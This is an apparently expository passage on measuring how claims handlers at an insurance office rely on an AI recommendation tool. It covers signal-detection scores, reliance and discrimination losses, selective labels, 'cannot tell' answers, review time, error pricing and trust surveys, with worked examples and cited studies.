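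The office can collect handlers' first judgments on a sample of claims. It would pick the audit claims when they arrive, about one per handler per working day. For a random half of them, the screen would hide the recommendation and the panel until the handler entered a first judgment. For the other half, handlers would see the usual screen.

The comparison between the halves matters because people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, though the evidence on this is limited. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction straight away. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed that experiment. If handlers at the office follow recommendations less often on the claims where they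 answer first, RAIR and RSR describe the sampled claims better than they describe normal work.

Half of the audit would yield about 55 claims a month in which the handler's first judgment was right and the tool's recommendation was wrong, enough to estimate RSR to within roughly 10 to 13 percentage points. If handlers don't have time for even this, a colleague can decide some of the same claims without the tool. The office can then measure its unaided accuracy, but it can't tell whether any particular handler changed their mind.

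### Signal detection

In month 6, handlers followed more of both the right and the wrong recommendations. They may have become more willing to follow whatever the tool recommended, or worse at noticing when it was wrong. Signal detection theory can separate these possibilities. It assumes that right recommendations look sounder to the handler on average, although some wrong ones look sounder than some right ones. It also assumes that the handler follows any recommendation that looks sounder than some threshold.

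Two numbers describe the handler. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong recommendations make. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. A criterion of zero lies midway between the two averages, and a negative one is lenient, meaning that the handler follows recommendations that look fairly doubtful. If H is the share of right recommendations followed and F is the share of wrong ones followed, then:

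- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 40% becomes −0.253. For month 1, with shares of 80% and 40%, d′ is about 1.10 and c is −0.29. For month 6, with shares of 92% and 70%, d′ is 0.88 and c is −0.96.

The fall in d′ means that handlers became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and the fall in c means that they lowered their threshold for following any recommendation. If d′ had stayed at 1.10 while the threshold fell far enough for handlers to follow 92% of right recommendations, they would have followed about 62% of wrong ones. The lower threshold therefore accounts for about 22 of the 30 percentage points by which over-reliance rose.

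The office can also be much surer that the threshold moved than that sensitivity fell. With only 150 wrong recommendations a month, the fall of 0.21 in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.33, so handlers may not have become any worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The shift of 0.67 in c has a margin of only about 0.17. Both margins assume that every decision is independent, and they would be wider if a few handlers accounted for most of the change. The formulas also assume that handlers' impressions of right recommendations vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, a large move in the threshold can look like a change in sensitivity.

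The rates in earlier experiments give a d′ of about 0.3 for Mishra and colleagues' used-car participants without written rationales, which means these participants could barely tell good advice from bad. For the factory workers inspecting circuit boards, d′ was about 2.6 without heatmaps and 4.1 with them.

The calculation often fails for a single handler. If a handler saw four wrong recommendations in a month and followed none of them, F is zero, and z(0) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of recommendations followed and 1 to the total. F then becomes 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no information, so individual scores still require many months of data.

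A lenient threshold can be reasonable. Because the tool is usually right, a handler with the month 1 sensitivity would have been most accurate with a threshold that led them to follow about 98% of right recommendations and 85% of wrong ones. Their accuracy would have been about 86%, barely better than the tool alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, so the office can't choose a target until it has decided how much each kind of error matters.

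AI recommendations can change how much evidence people need before making a judgment without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to report a theme than people without AI, and the estimated shift was larger for those who also saw an explanation (0.34, compared with 0.19 for a recommendation alone). In both recommendation groups, this threshold fell further between the ten practice puzzles and the ten test puzzles. Another group explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation, and its threshold did not differ significantly from that of people without AI.

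Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity (d′), but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold (c), so an office should not assume that its most experienced staff are immune to a shift in threshold. In this experiment, both measures described judgments about the puzzle rather than the advice. The claims office could likewise calculate them from how often handlers refer honest and dishonest claims, regardless of what the tool recommended.

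The results also depend on which cases the analyst includes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection only to cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. By that method, the claims handlers' criterion in month 1 is a strict +0.62 instead of −0.29. Both figures are correct. Handlers followed most recommendations because they already agreed with them, but when they disagreed, they usually kept their own decision.

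Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 versions. The researchers found no clear overall pattern in how these affected sensitivity or the criterion.

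### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong cases

The month 6 figures seem to support both increasing and reducing handlers' reliance on the tool. Handlers' final decisions were more accurate than their first judgments (69%) but less accurate than the tool (85%), which suggests that they should rely on it more. Yet 105 of their 173 mistakes came from following wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should rely on it less. Guo and colleagues attribute such contradictions to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which does not separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

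Their framework measures what each problem costs. The starting point is the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person ends up siding with the AI. At the claims office it rose from 32% (120 of 380) to 70% (267 of 380). The analyst then calculates four scores:

1. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always trusting the first judgment or always following the AI. For the office it is 85%.
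2. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision maker who uses all the available information to choose between the first judgment and the AI's answer in each case.
3. The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision maker's score if they had to side with the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
4. The actual score is what people achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, the cost of siding with the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score is the discrimination loss, the cost of siding with it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, so that they can compare different tasks. Percentage points are easier to read for a single office:

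| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Constrained benchmark | 81.0% | 95.7% |
| Actual accuracy | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Reliance loss | 15.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Discrimination loss | 4.0 points | 13.0 points |

By this account, handlers in month 1 lost most by siding with the tool too rarely. By month 6 they sided with it about as often as they should have, but on the wrong claims. They need help identifying doubtful recommendations, and telling them to trust the tool less would not fix the problem. Discrimination loss rose partly because people who side with the tool more often have more chances to do so wrongly. Handlers who picked at random which disagreements to concede would have lost about 7 points in month 1 and 15 in month 6.

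The 96% benchmark is optimistic because it assumes that an ideal handler could settle every disagreement from the file, and would fail only on the 40 claims where the first judgment and the recommendation were both wrong. If the files held no clue to which recommendations were wrong, the best policy would be to follow every recommendation, and a reliance level of 70% would be too low. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a second, cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. The office could group claims by type and amount, and should trust a diagnosis only if both benchmarks support it.

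Guo and colleagues reanalysed responses to the law school test questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people had seemed to over-rely on the AI when it explained its answers. Participants sided with the AI more often than an ideal decision maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source. The researchers suggest designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to fail, instead of how it reached its answer.

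They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which the AI was far better than the participants. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so people could add almost nothing with their own judgment, and no explanation could have made the pair much better than the AI alone. An office should compare the two early, because a low score from handlers means little if they have little room to improve on the tool.

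### When the correct answer is late, missing or one-sided

All of these measures except agreement and the weight of advice require knowing the correct answer, and in most workplaces earlier decisions determine which answers become known. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would reoffend only if a judge releases them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, admissions and health care as examples, and describes using only the accepted cases as the naive solution.

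At the claims office, investigators examine referred claims, but claims that handlers paid may never be checked again. Suppose that 100 of the 150 wrong recommendations in month 6 were "pay" and 50 were "refer", and that handlers followed 70% of each. They would have paid 70 claims that they should have referred, and those errors would stay hidden. They would have referred the other 30, and investigators would have confirmed that they were right. The investigation files would therefore contain only 30 wrong "pay" recommendations, all overridden, and over-reliance on "pay" would appear to be zero.

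Wrong "refer" recommendations have the opposite effect. The files would contain the 35 that handlers followed and none of the 15 that they overrode, so over-reliance would appear to be 100%. Combining both kinds of wrong recommendation gives 35 of 65, or 54%, when the true rate is 70%. More files would not correct the error. The monthly audit avoids it by selecting claims at random, whether or not the handler paid them.

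An organisation without such an audit can try to estimate the missing answers from similar cases. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that these methods rest on strong assumptions. They usually assume that cases which look alike in the records are alike, which is wrong if handlers act on information missing from the records, such as a caller's hesitation on the phone. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision makers have such information, the data may only narrow the answer to a range unless the analyst adds assumptions.

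Reporting a range is often the honest choice for an audit as well. Suppose the auditors had reviewed 30 more claims in month 6 where handlers followed the recommendation, but could not determine whether any of those recommendations were right. Over-reliance would still be 70% (105 of 150) if all 30 were right, but would be 75% (135 of 180) if all were wrong.

When no outcome exists, expert judgment can substitute for it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) predicts whether patients would recover when doctors' treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes the recovery. It scores predictions against outcomes when these are certain and against experts' judgments of what would have happened when they are not, keeping the two groups separate. The claims office can likewise record whether documents or a panel settled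 each answer. The panel should not see the tool's recommendation, because its members may over-rely on it too.

The correct answer to a case is sometimes known only later, as when a fraud comes to light a year after payment. To compare months fairly, the office should score each one after the same delay, such as 90 days after it ends. Otherwise the latest month will usually seem to contain fewer wrong recommendations than earlier ones.

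*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that results depend partly on luck, so even an outcome known for certain can be a poor guide to the quality of a decision. A handler who pays a claim with a clean file has decided well even if the customer later confesses to fraud. When the auditors judge handlers, they should therefore ask what the file supported on the day of the decision.

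### Recording "cannot tell"

When a screen offers only "pay" and "refer", the log doesn't show whether the handler was undecided. A handler who can't decide might refer every such claim to be safe. Each referral is then logged as following the tool if it recommended "refer", and as an override if it recommended "pay". The reliance figures therefore count the same uncertainty as reliance in some cases and as disagreement in others.

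AI advice seems to make people much less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used almost always got them wrong.

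In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Without payment for accuracy, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some people with AI must have dropped answers they could have got right. The average confidence of the group with AI was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for the group without it.

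In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the experiment where people were reminded of these stakes at every question, they declined to answer more often, but still less often with AI (8%) than without it (41%). In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does at the claims office. There, people with no money at stake declined 35% of the questions when they had no AI and 1% when its answer was on the screen.

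The study used film trivia, and the AI's answers were almost always wrong, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an insurance tool that is right 85% of the time. The participants didn't choose the questions, and anyone who expected the AI to be right, as it often is, had a reason to answer. This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that the drop can't be sensible delegation because the advice was bad. The result still matters for monitoring, because an organisation may depend on people declining to answer when they are unsure, and an answer on the screen can nearly eliminate that response. For example, letting fraud analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague helps only if the analysts notice their doubts.

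The office should therefore add a "cannot tell" button that sends the claim to a senior handler, and offer the same option when it asks for a first judgment. Analysts then have to decide how to count these answers. In Berger and colleagues' data on faked videos, some people placed their answer exactly at the midpoint of the scale, and the analysis assigned these answers at random to "fake" or "genuine". This keeps every case but treats an admission of doubt as a guess. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could recognise AI teammates, reported "not sure" answers separately and left them out of the signal detection figures.

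Separate reporting suits the claims office better. The office can report the shares of right recommendations that handlers followed, rejected and passed to a senior handler, and the same shares for wrong ones. Passing on a wrong recommendation is a partial success because the senior handler may catch the error, while passing on a right one mainly takes extra time.

The office can track the overall share of "cannot tell" answers week by week without waiting for the audit, because the measure needs no ground truth. If the share drops sharply after launch, the tool may have resolved real doubts, or handlers may have stopped noticing them. The office can find out which by auditing extra claims of the kinds that handlers used to answer "cannot tell", but only if it began recording those answers before the tool arrived.

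## Weighing decision quality against speed

Handlers at the claims office spent an average of 6 minutes reviewing a claim in month 1 and 4 minutes in month 6. They may be doing the same checks faster because they have learned where to look in a file. They may also have learned which kinds of recommendation they can safely trust and stopped checking those, or they may have stopped looking at the file at all. The average would fall in each case, so the office cannot interpret it without also measuring decision quality.

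### Total, queue and active review time

The time from a claim's arrival to the decision includes queue time, when the claim is waiting, and active review time, when a handler is examining it. Only active review time is evidence of how carefully handlers check claims. Queue time can rise while active review time falls, as can happen in code review when programmers using AI submit more code than reviewers can keep up with.

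| Measure | How to log it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | From the claim's arrival to the final decision | A backlog looks like careful review |
| Queue time | From arrival to first opening, plus any time the handler sets the claim aside | A claim that a handler opens early and ignores seems not to have waited |
| Active review time | Time when the claim is in the front window and the handler has recently scrolled, typed or clicked | A handler who reads a long document without touching the mouse seems idle |

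Software that records only when a claim was opened and decided will mismeasure active review time. A handler who opens a claim, goes to lunch and decides it afterwards appears to have studied it for an hour. If three claims are open in separate tabs for the same ten minutes, the log shows thirty minutes of review. When a handler approves twenty claims together from a list, each review time may be close to zero whether or not the handler read them. The office should therefore mark batch approvals in the log and analyse them separately. It should also watch a few handlers at work before deciding how many seconds without input count as idle.

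Researchers often discard or cap extreme times. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) timed an online task from one submission to the next, and removed outliers because some participants had disconnected or done something else. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) capped the time for each question at 60 seconds. Such rules suit short online tasks, but the longest reviews at a claims office may be the most careful. The office should choose its rule before it sees the results. It can use the median to describe how long a typical claim takes, but it needs the mean to calculate staff costs, because it pays for the long reviews too.

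Measured decision time also depends on when the timer starts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), explanations appeared word by word, and the timer started only when the full text was on the screen. At the average speed they set, a 100-word explanation would have taken about six seconds to appear, none of which would have been counted. An office that wants to know how much time its explanation panel adds has to start timing when the panel appears.

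### Plotting accuracy against time

People can usually make a decision more accurate by spending longer on it, although each extra minute tends to add less than the one before. Plotted as accuracy against review time, this speed-accuracy trade-off is a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Handlers who hurry move down the curve, saving time but losing accuracy. If they learn a better way to check claims, they move to a higher curve and can save time without losing accuracy.

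The curve describes one person deciding similar cases. Across different cases, slower decisions can be less accurate, because hard cases take longer and people still get them wrong more often. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether students would drop out of university. Their final decisions were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20, but this doesn't mean that thinking longer made their decisions worse. Comparing different people is not much more informative. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the correlation between users' total time and their accuracy was 0.325, so time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

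The office should therefore follow the same handlers over time on similar kinds of claim. It can plot each handler's monthly accuracy against their median active review time and join each handler's points with a line. Office-wide averages would hide handlers who moved in opposite directions. *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system* reports that AI assistance cut four radiologists' average reading time for mammograms by 19.5%, while their average accuracy rose from 0.769 to 0.800. That average doesn't show that one radiologist's accuracy rose from 0.80 to 1.00 and another's fell from 0.75 to 0.65, although chance could explain changes like these in so small a study.

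The office audits 25 claims per handler per month, so its monthly estimate of each handler's accuracy has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. It can sort the 40 handlers into four groups of ten according to how much their review time fell. Each group then has 250 audited claims a month, which reduces the margin of error for the group's accuracy to about 5 points.

Accuracy alone would still make performance look better than it is, because it rose between months 1 and 6 even though over-reliance rose too. The office therefore needs a second plot, with the share of wrong recommendations that handlers rejected on the vertical axis. If the groups that sped up most also had the largest falls in this share, they have probably stopped checking. If their share held steady, they more likely sped up through learning. Each group has only about 37 audited wrong recommendations a month, so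 the office should pool at least three months of data for this plot.

### Putting a price on errors

The plots can show that handlers gave up some checking for speed, but not whether the exchange was worth it. That depends on what time and errors cost. Suppose that a minute of a handler's time costs $1, and compare two ways of pricing the errors in the month 1 and month 6 audits:

| Cost of 1,000 claims | Month 1 | Month 6 |
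|---|---|---|
| Review time | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| All errors at $20 each | $4,600 | $3,460 |
| **Total if every error costs the same** | **$10,600** | **$7,460** |
| Wrong advice followed, at $200 each | $12,000 | $21,000 |
| Right advice rejected, at $10 each | $1,700 | $680 |
| **Total if following wrong advice costs more** | **$19,700** | **$25,680** |

Between month 1 and month 6, the cost of handling 1,000 claims fell by about 30% if the two errors are priced equally, but rose by about 30% with the unequal prices. If rejecting right advice costs $10, month 6 is cheaper as long as following wrong advice costs less than about $67. A manager who had already seen the audit could therefore justify either verdict by choosing a price above or below that figure. The office should set its prices before anyone reads the data, using past overpayments and the cost of investigations. It can publish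 the break-even price with the result, so that people who disagree with its estimate can see whether their own would change the verdict.

The second set of prices is a simplification. Following a wrong "pay" recommendation and rejecting a correct "refer" recommendation both lead to paying a claim that needed investigation. A real office should set prices by outcome, with one for a claim wrongly paid and another for a claim wrongly referred.

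In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance cut inexperienced readers' average time per scan from 228 to 164 seconds. With AI, they identified 100% of patients with aneurysms, up from 69%, and correctly cleared 66% of healthy patients, down from 81%, though that drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the value of the faster readings depends on how many unnecessary follow-ups a hospital would accept to avoid missing one aneurysm.

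### Whether explanations save time

An explanation speeds up work only if it saves more time than it takes to read. Suppose the claims panel takes 15 seconds to read and saves two minutes of searching whenever it points the handler to the right document. To save time overall, it has to point to the right document on more than one claim in eight.

Explanations often take more time than they save when the task is short, because there is little checking time to save. Chen and colleagues asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They took 6 to 7 seconds per item when they saw only the AI's verdict, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and the written reasons made people follow more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

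In the student dropout experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. Highlighting the important data nearly doubled the time they took to reach that decision, compared with showing the suggestion alone. A bar chart of the same information roughly tripled it, and a text version quadrupled it.

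In an experiment with 320 people, Marusich and colleagues compared showing an AI prediction alone with adding one of three written explanations, which ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only the prediction, and across the explanation groups much of the increase in reliance came from following wrong predictions. Those who saw the most persuasive explanation took longest to respond, even though response times excluded the time the text took to appear.

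Explanations that show people where to look have done better. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists looked for early signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They took 15.9 seconds per image when they saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and 11.7 seconds when they also saw boxes around suspicious regions. Accuracy was 75.8% without the boxes and 78.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors were still faster with the boxes, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

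The result is promising but uncertain. Three of the six doctors co-wrote the paper, which does not mention randomizing the order of the tasks, so practice may have helped in the task with boxes. Practice does not fully explain the result, however, because the doctors were no faster with the AI's prediction than without AI.

*HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool for checking the answers of AI agents that search the web. The tool opened the pages an agent used and highlighted the relevant evidence, while the comparison screen gave only links to the sources. Both screens also listed the agent's steps. The 14 participants took an average of 130.4 seconds to reach a correct answer with the tool and 167.7 seconds without it. They got 46 of 56 answers right with the tool and 42 without it. The time difference was almost the same when incorrect answers were included, which suggests that timing only correct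 answers did not hide fast, careless mistakes.

The format of written reasoning also affects how well people can check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact wrong step in a model's reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% with ordinary step-by-step text. Across these experiments, explanations saved time when they shortened a search but slowed people down when they added something to read. The tasks differ too much to prove that this pattern holds generally, but it fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier.

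Some studies adjust statistically for decision time, but this doesn't show whether a gain in accuracy is worth any extra time. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. They report that the benefit of the reasoning remained after they controlled for decision time. But a hospital has to pay for any extra time, so it needs to know both how much accuracy improved and how much decision time changed. The gain also may not come from the explanations, because the model itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases compared with 75%). On cases where the model was equally correct in every format,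 the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

### Experts under time pressure

A heavy workload can also force people to review faster. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common method of DNA sequencing.

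In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI followed a wrong AI estimate across that line. Rosbach and colleagues call this the automation bias rate. It is a share of all estimates, so it looks much lower than the share of wrong advice that people follow. Calculated the same way, the claims office's rate in month 6 would be 6.5%, because handlers gave up a correct first judgment on 65 of 1,000 claims, even though they followed 70% of wrong recommendations.

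Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. They occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with the countdown and without it. The errors did appear more severe with the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. But with only 19 errors in each condition and a wide spread within each, this difference could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

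Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two estimates by the same person. The AI's estimate always came with explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown on each one.

The order in which people see advice may change how they respond to time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that participants under time pressure answered faster but over-relied on the AI more when its advice came before their own answer than in the other arrangements. Participants without time pressure did not show this pattern.

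The pathology results also depend on how errors are scored. The AI reduced the experts' average error. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with it, 38 estimates became wrong and only 29 became right. A laboratory that cares about the threshold could reach a different conclusion from one that cares about average error, which is another reason to decide in advance how much each kind of error matters.

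### Moving time from easy cases to hard ones

Handlers can use the time they save on routine claims to review difficult ones more carefully. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 audited claims are routine and 200 are difficult, and that the tool is wrong on 80 of the routine claims and 70 of the difficult ones. Suppose an extra minute of review would let handlers catch another 2% of the wrong recommendations in either group. If following wrong advice costs $200, that minute saves an average of $0.40 on a routine claim and $1.40 on a difficult one. The minute costs $1, so it is worth spending only on the difficult claims.

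The overall average cannot show whether handlers are doing this. Two very different patterns would both give the office's 4 minutes:

| Average review time | Month 1 | Month 6, if handlers move time to difficult claims | Month 6, if handlers hurry everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims (800) | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Difficult claims (200) | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
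| All claims | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Share of review time spent on difficult claims | 33% | 60% | 30% |

*Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports a result that fits the first pattern. People answered questions about documents with the help of AI-generated links between the text and the figures. Their answers improved, but their total time did not change significantly. The paper suggests that they found details faster and used the saved time to double-check, although it did not measure this directly. In the eye disease experiment, by contrast, the boxes reduced average time on healthy, mild and moderate cases.

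People may also focus on cases that surprise them instead of difficult ones. In the student dropout experiment, participants spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. This saves time when both are right, but it leaves little chance of catching an error they share. At the claims office, handlers' first judgments and the tool's recommendations were both wrong on 40 of the 1,000 claims.

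To test whether handlers shift time from routine claims to difficult ones, the office should first define difficult claims by something the tool cannot affect, such as how long similar claims took before its launch. It can then compare how each handler's review time changed on the two kinds of claim. The office should also check whether handlers reject more of the wrong recommendations on difficult claims without rejecting many more of the right ones, because longer reviews may only mean that handlers have a longer panel to read.

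Handlers can spend the time they save on difficult claims only if their quota allows it. When reviews fall from 6 minutes to 4, a manager could raise the daily quota by half, which would leave no saved time for difficult claims. The office could instead keep the old quota for a randomly chosen half of the handlers for three months and raise it for the rest. The audit would then show whether the handlers with spare time used it on difficult claims, and whether the errors they caught were worth more than the extra claims the others decided.

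## Measuring trust and modelling how it moves

By month 6, handlers at the claims office review claims faster and follow 70% of the tool's wrong recommendations. They may believe that the tool is nearly always right, or they may doubt it but have no time to check. Showing them the audit results could correct a mistaken belief, but would not help handlers who already know about the errors. The office cannot tell the two groups apart from decision records, so it has to ask handlers why they follow the tool.

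### Ways of asking

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire on trust in automated systems in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Of these, seven express trust, such as that the system is dependable, and five express distrust, such as that it is deceptive. An office that uses the questionnaire can compare its results with many published studies. However, one of the trust statements is "I am familiar with the system", and agreement with it will rise with experience even if trust does not. An office that tracks the same people for a year should report that item separately.

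| Way of asking | Use in a live product | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full 12-item scale | At launch and about once a year | Too long to repeat often |
| Short scale of three to five statements | Monthly, to follow a trend | Does not show which kinds of case people distrust |
| One question after a decision, such as "How much did you trust this recommendation?" | On a small random sample of cases | Interrupts work, and may prompt the user to check |
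| Estimate of accuracy, such as "On how many of your last 20 difficult claims was the tool right?" | Every month or quarter, for each kind of case | People may answer from a few memorable errors |

Only the accuracy estimate can be checked against a correct answer, which the audit supplies. An average of 5.2 out of 7 on a trust scale is neither too high nor too low by itself, so the office can use the scales to see whether trust is rising or falling, but not whether it is justified.

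Users' estimates of accuracy can also drift when the system has not changed. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with systems whose accuracy stayed constant. In the first, people reviewed a system that detected objects in images, and all groups thought it became less accurate over time. In the other two, people reviewed a system that identified the topic of a text, and all groups thought it became more accurate. A fall in users' estimates is therefore weak evidence that a system has got worse.

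The first experiment also showed that correcting a system can lower trust in it. Participants who adjusted the boxes the system drew around objects thought it less accurate, and trusted it less, than participants who only marked its answers right or wrong. If the claims office let handlers correct the panel's reasons, their trust might fall because they would spend more time on the tool's mistakes.

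### When only some people answer

Suppose 24 of the 40 handlers answer a monthly question about trust on a scale from 0 to 100. The office can use its decision records to see who did not answer. Among the 20 handlers who follow the tool most, 8 answered, with an average trust score of 80. Among the 20 who follow it least, 16 answered, with an average of 60. The plain average of the 24 answers is 67, but giving the two halves of the staff equal weight raises it to 70.

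This correction assumes that the handlers who did not answer resemble those in the same half who did. They may not, because people who have stopped thinking about the tool may be the least likely to answer questions about it. Without any assumption about the 16 who did not answer, the true average could be anywhere from 40 to 80.

Raising the response rate helps more than any correction. The office could pick ten handlers at random each month, repeating no one until all 40 have been picked, and give them five minutes of paid time to answer. Each handler would then answer three times a year. Handlers also need to know that their managers will not see individual answers, because they may hide their distrust if they think it will look like resistance to the new tool. The office can still link answers to decisions through the handler codes in its records.

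### Calibration for each kind of claim

To test calibration, the office compares handlers' estimates with the audit for each kind of claim. The tool is wrong on 80 of the 800 routine claims in a month's audit and on 70 of the 200 difficult ones. Suppose handlers think it is equally reliable on both:

| | Handlers' average estimate | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims (800) | 85% | 90% | 5 points too low |
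| Difficult claims (200) | 85% | 65% | 20 points too high |
| All claims | 85% | 85% | None |

Handlers trust the tool too much on the claims where they most need to check it, but an office that asked only about the tool in general would conclude that trust was perfectly calibrated. The audit's margin of error is about 7 points for difficult claims and 2 points for routine ones, so chance in the audit is unlikely to explain either gap.

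Averaging across people can hide errors in the same way. If half the handlers put the tool's accuracy on difficult claims at 40% and the other half at 90%, the average estimate of 65% is right, but every handler is wrong by 25 points. The office should therefore calculate each handler's gap first and report the average size of the gaps, ignoring direction, alongside the average estimate.

A handler's estimates may match the audit by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that the research that introduced calibrated trust counts trust as calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who would guess 85% for any office software does not meet that standard. Researchers usually test for this by changing how reliable a system is and measuring whether people rely on it more or less. A live office should not make its tool worse on purpose, but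 it can use changes that happen anyway. If an update lowers accuracy on one kind of claim, handlers' estimates for that kind should fall and their other estimates should stay the same.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

People who say they trust a system more tend to follow it more, but the correlation is moderate. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, 208 people assessed the system's verdicts and then answered questions about trust. The correlation between their trust scores and how often they used the verdicts was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. Each person made only eight decisions, which makes the measure of reliance noisy and could have weakened the correlation. Because the trust questions came last, following the system may also have raised people's trust in it, rather than trust leading them to follow it.

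The paper also reports a negative correlation between trust and agreement within each of the three explanation groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), even though the overall correlation is positive. This could happen only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance, and the researchers found no significant difference in either. Some of these figures are probably wrong, perhaps because of a reversed sign. If the three correlations were really positive, they would average about 0.29, which would suggest a weaker link than the overall figure does.

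*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which tested a system that chooses what information to show people, found closer agreement. Participants' stated trust was broadly consistent with how often they followed advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Trust is the Same* that some studies measure trust by asking people and others by observing their reliance, so readers also need to check what a study means by trust.

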